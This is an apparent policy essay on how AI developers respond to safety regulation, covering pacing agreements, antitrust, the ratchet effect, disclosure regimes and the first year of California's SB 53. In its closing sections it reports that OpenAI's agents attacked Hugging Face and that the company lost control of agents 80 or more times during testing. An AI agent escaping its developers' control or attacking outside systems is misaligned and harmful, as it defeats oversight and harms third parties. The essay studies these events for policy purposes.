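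Frontier developers could borrow staff from one another to inspect security and incident response, because they could learn the most from these inspections and would expose the least that a competitor could steal. They would do better to leave inspections of training methods to outsiders. INPO's schedule of one visit every two years is also far too slow for a pacing agreement with a deadline of six and a half months, as in the Calder example.

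### How published prices helped Danish concrete makers

The delay condition applies equally to prices. Suppose Calder and Marlow keep their prices high. Then R is the profit at the high price, T is the profit from secretly undercutting the other, and P is the profit in a price war. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret discounts are what usually undermine such arrangements. Anything that exposes discounts sooner reduces k and makes the high price easier to sustain.

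Denmark's competition authority accidentally made it easier for concrete makers to collude. Makers of ready-mixed concrete used to negotiate confidential discounts with their customers. In 1993, the authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions, hoping that buyers would shop around. Within a year, average prices of those grades had risen by 15 to 20 per cent, while general inflation was about 2 per cent.

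In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997), Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that neither a construction boom nor a capacity shortage explained much of the price rise. They concluded that publication had weakened competition by letting each firm see its rivals' discounts. Their evidence covers one product in one small country over a short period, without a comparable market where prices stayed secret. But the size and timing of the increase make their explanation the most plausible.

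Publishing prices doesn't always have this effect. When Israel required supermarkets to put their prices online in 2015, Ater and Rigbi found that prices fell by 4 to 5 per cent, partly because newspapers and the chains used the data to compare stores. The outcome seems to depend on whether customers or competitors use the information more. A few AI companies that study every page their rivals publish look more like the concrete makers, although large business customers might use the data too.

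Companies can also agree to do less than they could. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust, and agreed on the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid. The European Commission found in 2021 that they had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million, while Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

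AI developers could reach a similar understanding about safety. Disclosing each company's safety spending would expose cuts, but it could also discourage increases. Suppose Calder could win cautious customers by spending twice as much on safeguards as its rivals. If quarterly reports show every developer's spending, the rivals will see the increase and match it before Calder gains many customers, so Calder may decide not to spend more. All the developers could then settle at whatever level the law requires.

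### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price fixing between competitors without asking whether it did any good. They judge many other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. No court has decided which approach applies to an agreement between AI companies to slow down.

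Supporters argue that a pacing agreement resembles a safety standard more than a cartel. Gan points to Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and to the development of standards. Gan's model also supports treating limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output. Under a common rule, companies would move computing power from research to serving customers, so customers might get more use of today's AI models while they waited longer for better ones. But Gan's model doesn't include prices, and Gan says it doesn't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

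Opponents reply that these companies compete mainly to supply better models, so an agreement to delay them would restrict output. It would also spare the largest developers some of the cost of keeping up with one another. Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz among critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Horowitz's firm invests in AI companies that might want to overtake today's leaders, so he has an interest in the outcome, as do the leaders who favour pacing.

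The Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) helps the opponents. The engineers' society had barred its members from bidding against one another on price, and argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could distinguish their case by showing that their agreement covered only a specific danger and that they still competed on everything else, but the danger alone wouldn't justify the agreement.

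The uncertainty itself discourages cooperation. A company that loses an antitrust case may have to pay its victims three times their losses. The Justice Department will say in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, but that doesn't stop private parties from suing. One law limits damages to the actual loss for research ventures reported to the government, but an agreement to do less research may not qualify. Even the Accord's promise of regular meetings to set standards may raise antitrust concerns, according to a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring that Gan cites.

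Developers can restrain themselves without an agreement. American courts allow a company to watch its rivals and independently decide to match them. Calder could announce that it will halt at a certain danger level as long as it sees others do the same, and Marlow could make its own decision. But such a public offer comes close to an invitation to collude, and regulators would scrutinize any reporting system set up to support it.

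A law that set the same limit for every developer would remove most of this legal risk, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement with each other. They would still lobby over the level of the limit, and the largest could press for one that hurt smaller competitors most. A legislature could reduce that danger by giving the limit an expiry date and requiring the regulator to show what hazard the limit addresses.

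Developers could also avoid seeing one another's figures. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) includes a version of its scheme in which developers hire the same auditor to test their models and agree to pause when a model fails. A shared auditor can become a go-between for a cartel, so it should pass on as little as possible. For a pacing agreement, the auditor would only need to tell each developer every month or two whether the others had stayed within the limit. Information about prices, customers, release dates and safety budgets could go only to the regulator.

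## How observation changes conduct over years

A shared auditor can tell Marlow whether Calder stayed within the limit last month, but not what Calder would have done without an auditor. This matters because audits can end when regulators lose funding or laws change. Some developers will behave well only while someone is watching. At others, years of outside checks may change who works there, which tests run automatically and what managers want.

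### Telling the two apart

Both kinds of developer have the same record while the checks last, but they behave differently when the chance of detection falls or where it was never high.

Eric Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) found that American air was slightly cleaner on days when official monitors were running. Many of these monitors measure particles only one day in six, on dates that the Environmental Protection Agency publishes in advance, but satellites pass over every day. The satellite data showed about 1.6 per cent less particle pollution on monitoring days than on other days, and the gap was wider when a city risked breaching the legal limit. Some of the improvement therefore occurred only on monitoring days.

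A regulator could look for a similar gap at Calder by comparing weeks when Calder expected an inspection with weeks when it did not. The comparison needs records that Calder didn't expect outsiders to read, such as the ones investigators obtain after an incident. Alternatively, the regulator could look at work the law doesn't cover. For example, the law might require Calder to publish its hacking results but not its work on deception. If the deception work also improves, Calder's habits have probably changed. If it shrinks, Calder has only moved effort to the work it must publish.

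It is hard to infer a developer's motives from either test. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for eleven months on platforms used by contractors, where outsiders were unlikely to look, but an ordinary oversight would explain this just as well as indifference.

Good conduct can also outlast strict checks even if a developer's managers still think only about money. Calder's first four-week halt puts $308 million at risk. Suppose the safeguards it builds are reusable, so the next halt takes one week and puts $77 million at risk. With a $1.2 billion fine, the detection probability needed to deter Calder falls from 26 per cent to about 6 per cent. A regulator that was strict in the early years could then relax its checks considerably.

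### The ratchet effect

Soviet factory managers had reason to hold back their performance, because planners raised the next year's target after a good year. Martin Weitzman modelled this problem in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). A regulator could recreate it by basing developers' future requirements on their published results.

Suppose the law requires models to refuse 80 per cent of dangerous hacking requests. This year Calder could reach 95 per cent for an extra $20 million, and publishing that figure would win $60 million from cautious customers. Next year's model will be more capable and harder to protect, so reaching 95 per cent instead of 80 will cost an extra $110 million.

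If the minimum stays at 80, Calder reaches 95 this year, gains $40 million, and goes back to 80 next year. But if the regulator makes this year's best published figure next year's minimum, reaching 95 now forces Calder to spend the $110 million next year, and this wins no customers because every developer has to meet the same minimum. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, that loss is worth $100 million today, more than the $40 million gain. Calder therefore stops at 80 in the first year, and the regulator never learns that 95 was possible.

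Weitzman's general result covers a company that expects to face such a regulator for many years. Let the company earn b for each point above the minimum, let the minimum rise each year by a share λ of the amount by which the company beat it, and let r be the discount rate. An extra point is then worth only

b × r/(r + λ).

With r at 10 per cent and λ at 50 per cent, the company keeps a sixth of the reward.

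Competition weakens this effect. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (2011), a laboratory experiment by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, found that workers held back a lot when neither they nor the firms faced competition, but hardly at all when either did. If Marlow is going to publish 95 anyway, Calder gains nothing by hiding what it can do. Calder may even want a higher minimum if meeting it would cost Marlow much more than it would cost Calder.

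When a standard is based on the industry's best performers, each firm has more influence over it if the industry is small. The US Clean Air Act bases its minimum standard for toxic air pollution from existing plants on the average of the best-performing 12 per cent, so one clean plant among hundreds barely changes it. For industries with fewer than 30 plants, the minimum is the average of the best five. Under a similar rule for five frontier developers, each would account for a fifth of the average.

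The American state laws set no numerical minimum for safety, so regulators do not yet have one to raise when developers exceed it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the nearest equivalent, Anthropic's commitment to try to match a competitor's safeguards when it has strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same. That ties Anthropic's standard to its rivals' performance, so Anthropic has no reason to hide its own performance. A regulator could set minimums the same way, or fix each one for several years so that developers benefit from exceeding it before it rises.

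### When the law enforces a developer's own promises

California fines large developers that break their own safety frameworks. The fines make their safety commitments more credible but also riskier to make.

Suppose that a public promise to halt for four weeks after a serious warning would win Calder $50 million in business. There is a 20 per cent chance that keeping the promise will turn out to be too expensive, in which case Calder will break it, everyone will find out, and Calder will lose $100 million in goodwill. On average the promise is worth $30 million, so Calder makes it. A $1 million fine for breaking it would hardly change that. But if a finding that Calder broke the law also cost it $200 million in lawsuits and cancelled contracts, the promise would lose about $10 million on average, and Calder would do better not to make it.

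A developer in that position could drop the promise, word it vaguely, or put it in a document that the law doesn't enforce.

The first public allegation of a breach centred on vague wording. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for hacking risk in its own framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the watchdog group the Midas Project accused the company of skipping safeguards that the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had only proxies for such autonomy, not a definitive test. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found no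 ambiguity. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI wrote its framework before the law took effect, so it can't have chosen the wording to escape the law. But if ambiguous wording protects a developer once, the developer has little reason to write more precisely next time.

Developers have also begun to separate their legally required commitments from their voluntary ones. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that in December 2025 Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. The plan appeared in a new Frontier Compliance Framework, while Anthropic's older Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. TensorFeed, a small AI news site, reports that OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. A company can still follow its voluntary policy, but it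 has more freedom to change that policy than its compliance framework.

On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The old policy implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The new one drops that commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves protection against theft by governments into the second group.

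One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that it had found its danger thresholds much harder to judge than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the tests could not show that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic also cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

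Williams and Freund add a reason like the testing problem described earlier. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it.

SB 53 is not part of any of these explanations. The timing is consistent with the idea that developers promise less when their promises are enforceable, but Anthropic had already addressed SB 53 in a separate document, and competition alone would explain the change. The law may even have preserved some coverage of nuclear risks. Version 3.0 no longer covers nuclear and radiological risks, but the December compliance framework, written for a law that names both, did cover nuclear risks.

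People also disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think the company broke its word. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without them. Few readers seem to have understood the pledge that way. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic's staff had never described the pledge as conditional on what other companies did.

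Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added more disclosure, including a risk report every three to six months that also covers internal models posing significant extra risk. Outside review of the report is required only in narrow circumstances. The new safety goals are public, but Anthropic calls them "nonbinding" and grades its own progress. By late May it had published three more versions of the policy.

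Williams and Freund came to see the update more favourably because they preferred an honest policy to a pledge that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. Their main worry about the rest of the industry was that other developers would use the update as an excuse to promise less. The evidence since then is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth", since some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules on who decides. One would expect roughly this result from a law that requires a framework but lets the company choose its contents.

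### Outside checks and inside motives

A fine can weaken the motive it is meant to support. Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) followed ten day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks. After the first four weeks, six of them began charging parents about $3 for picking up a child more than ten minutes late, and late pick-ups at those centres roughly doubled. When the centres dropped the fine near the end of the study, parents kept coming late at the higher rate, apparently because they had come to see lateness as a service they could buy.

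Calder would barely notice California's maximum fine of $1 million, so its managers could come to see the fine as the price of breaking the law, much as day-care parents came to see a fine for late pickup as the price of arriving late. An engineer who used to argue for a halt because it was right might be told that the legal department has calculated the cost of continuing. But the parents faced only a small payment, whereas a breach of SB 53 also brings publicity and possibly a lawsuit, so the comparison is mainly a reason not to rely on the fine.

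Outside scrutiny can also strengthen internal commitments. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel studied American industrial plants that had promised the EPA they would police themselves. Plants were more likely to follow through where regulators watched closely, and less likely if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. Regulators didn't choose at random which plants to watch or threaten, so existing differences between the plants may explain some of this result.

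Safety staff can cite a requirement when they argue for safeguards inside a company. By Anthropic's own account, its old policy helped in this way by making safeguards a condition of launching a model, which made their importance clear to a growing workforce and led the company to build better filters against weapons requests. The filters outlasted the pause commitment, but the new policy still promises to keep them, so their survival doesn't show what Anthropic would do without any promise.

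If a developer's motives depend on its staff, they can be lost when staff leave. A developer that dismisses its most outspoken safety researchers, or frightens those who remain, could keep all its written procedures but have few people left who would insist on following them.

### Compliance costs and the size of firms

Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a large company as for a small one. If lawyers, reports and record systems cost $10 million a year, an invented figure, that is 0.025 per cent of Calder's $40 billion revenue, but 2 per cent for a company with revenue of $500 million and 20 per cent for one with $50 million.

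SB 53 puts most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic gave the exemption for smaller companies as one of its reasons for endorsing the law. Critics still thought the burden was too heavy. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wrote that the bill would make developers spend significant time and resources on hypothetical risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

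Compliance costs could rise if every state writes its own definitions. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* cites a Michigan bill that has no computing threshold and would cover any company that spent $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. The foundation generally favours light regulation and offers no measurement of compliance costs. Nobody seems to have published one for SB 53.

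European privacy law provides better evidence. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites before and after enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation began in May 2018. Within a week, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. Both changes had faded overall by the end of the year, but they lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

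Paperwork can't concentrate frontier AI much further, because the industry is already highly concentrated and a training run costs far more than any report. The effect would probably fall on companies just below the top, which might sell themselves to a larger developer instead of building their own compliance department. In the race models, fewer competitors meant less danger, but a regulator facing only three developers would find it harder to offend any of them.

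### How developers shape the rules

Regulated companies also change the law that regulates them. Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety policy in September 2023, and by December 2025 METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one. Legislators in California, New York and Brussels built on those policies. A developer that expects its voluntary policy to become law has a reason to include only commitments it can accept, or can meet more cheaply than its rivals.

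CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that modest bills that mirrored industry practice had become law, while the most demanding had stalled. California followed this pattern. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits of the largest developers and a means of shutting models down. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that several of these developers fiercely opposed the bill, and describes SB 53 as the compromise that followed. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that Meta lobbied against SB 1047, opposed New York's RAISE Act through industry groups and called for federal law to override the states.

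Legislators may copy industry practice because no other practice exists, so this pattern doesn't prove that lobbying decided the outcome. Companies also change their positions. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI opposed the 2024 bill, supported SB 53 only after the governor had signed it, and in August 2026 asked for the law to cover models still in training. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and stricter rules were likely with or without the company's support. Asking for them gave it a chance to influence the wording.

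Experts also move between companies and government. One contributor to the Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53 has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's emergency office. Governments need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people have worked with a developer, so the state would lose some of its best candidates if it required a waiting period between jobs.

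### The Toxics Release Inventory

The longest experiment in changing companies through disclosure alone is the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, two years after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American factories above a certain size must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the EPA publishes the figures, but the law doesn't limit the releases.

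The first figures from the US Toxics Release Inventory came out in June 1989. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Konar and Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the 40 companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

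Reported releases of chemicals listed throughout 1988 to 1999 fell by about 45 per cent over that period. Part of the fall was real, but nobody knows exactly how much. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA ran a voluntary reduction programme at the same time, so disclosure doesn't explain the whole decline.

Some of the reported decline was not real. Factories need not report a chemical if they use less than a threshold amount, so a factory that drops just below the threshold disappears from the figures even though it still pollutes. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this could account for up to 40 per cent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. If the national figure had the same flaw, which is a large assumption, the true decline would have been closer to 27 per cent than 45.

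Factories may also estimate their releases instead of measuring them. De Marchi and Hamilton's *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006) compared factories' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported cuts did not always show up in the air. For lead and nitric acid, it also found patterns in the digits of the reported numbers that suggested inaccurate reporting.

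Disclosure seems to have worked better where the results were harder to manipulate. From 1998, American water utilities had to tell customers about violations of drinking water standards, and large utilities had to mail the report to every household. Bennear and Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts systems from 1990 to 2003 in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008). Mailing the reports reduced total violations by 30 to 44 per cent. The utilities still took the samples themselves, but they had to follow set testing procedures and meet existing standards.

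AI developers' reports on training are like factories' estimates of their own emissions, except that outsiders have no equivalent of an air monitor outside the fence to check them against. A steady fall in reported incidents could therefore mean safer training, fewer people looking for incidents or a narrower definition of an incident.

### What happened when someone began inspecting auditors

Auditors of American companies used to review one another. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, Congress created a public board in 2002 to inspect them. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms then left the market. These tended to be the weaker firms, and their former clients got stricter audits from their new auditors. Compliance costs reduced competition, but they also drove out auditors that the public was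 better off without.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) had to inspect foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, but some governments, including China's, refused to let it in for years. Researchers could therefore compare auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Phillip Lamoreaux found in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. Their clients also manipulated earnings less. The threat of inspection seemed to improve audits even before inspectors visited.

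Such improvements may be more than a show for the inspector. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) found that the same foreign auditors' work for clients with no American listing, which the board had no power to examine, also improved after inspections began, compared with the work of auditors who weren't inspected. Audit firms train their staff and write their manuals for all their clients at once, so it may have been easier to improve every audit than to keep two standards. The study measured audit quality only indirectly, from clients' accounts.

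A developer might respond the same way if it uses the same test software and safety team for every model. That would be less likely if it kept a separate team for the models that inspectors see.

There is much less evidence on what happens when inspections of auditors stop. The nearest case is the end of a requirement to be audited. In 2004, Britain freed many smaller private companies from compulsory audits, and some kept theirs anyway. Lennox and Pittman's *Voluntary Audits versus Mandatory Audits* (2011) found that those companies' credit ratings rose, although nothing about their audits had changed, while the ratings of companies that dropped their audits fell. Lenders could now tell which companies wanted an audit, which they couldn't do while audits were compulsory.

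### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026, which is too short a time to change a company's habits, or at least for any change to be visible. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that early in the year the state's emergency office had contact details for reports but no official reporting system.

| Duty on large developers | What the public could see by mid-November 2026 | What it still couldn't tell |
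|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Fuller frameworks from five leading developers; one disputed allegation of a breach | Whether the companies follow them |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Reports such as OpenAI's on GPT-5.3-Codex | How hard the company looked for dangers |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Nothing; the first yearly summary is due in 2027 | How many reports the state received |
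| Send the state summaries of internal-use risks | Nothing; the summaries are confidential | Whether they match the company's own records |

Several of the companies had frameworks before the law existed, so the law mainly made them legally binding. There is no public sign that California has fined anyone under the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, predicted in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to check compliance. That is largely what happened. A watchdog group made the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, and the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face from the two companies involved.

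The state then used other powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on 1 October, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. Neither is brought under SB 53, although the unfair competition law covers "unlawful" practices, which can include violations of other statutes.

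The suit asks for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. OpenAI says it lost control of agents 80 or more times during testing. If a court counted each time as one violation, the penalty would be about $200,000, though a court could count many more. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it works, which could cost the company much more. No court has ruled on any of this. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman as saying that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has found, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports.

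OpenAI gave the Attorney General's office a figure of 80 incidents. It is unclear how many of them, if any, it had also reported under SB 53, or was required to report. Nearly a year after that disclosure law took effect, the state was still using a lawsuit to find out what had happened. Bonta's office says the full extent of the problem remains unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

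*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later policy. It leaves some basic questions open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how the state should sort incident reports. It also says that California must build its capacity to evaluate developers' claims and ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents. Much of the year's most useful evidence came from company disclosures and outside investigations that SB 53 didn't require.

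New laws will help only slowly. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* confirms that Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, the two laws on AI auditors, on 9 September. Auditors must register from January 2029, though an order Newsom signed on 18 September moved some of the laws' deadlines forward by about a year.

On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations that go much further. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and require companies to report more kinds of incidents. It could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. If legislators agree, a developer will gain much less by writing a modest framework. But it will have to consider the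 ratchet effect before publishing a good result, because the officials who set the next baseline will read it.
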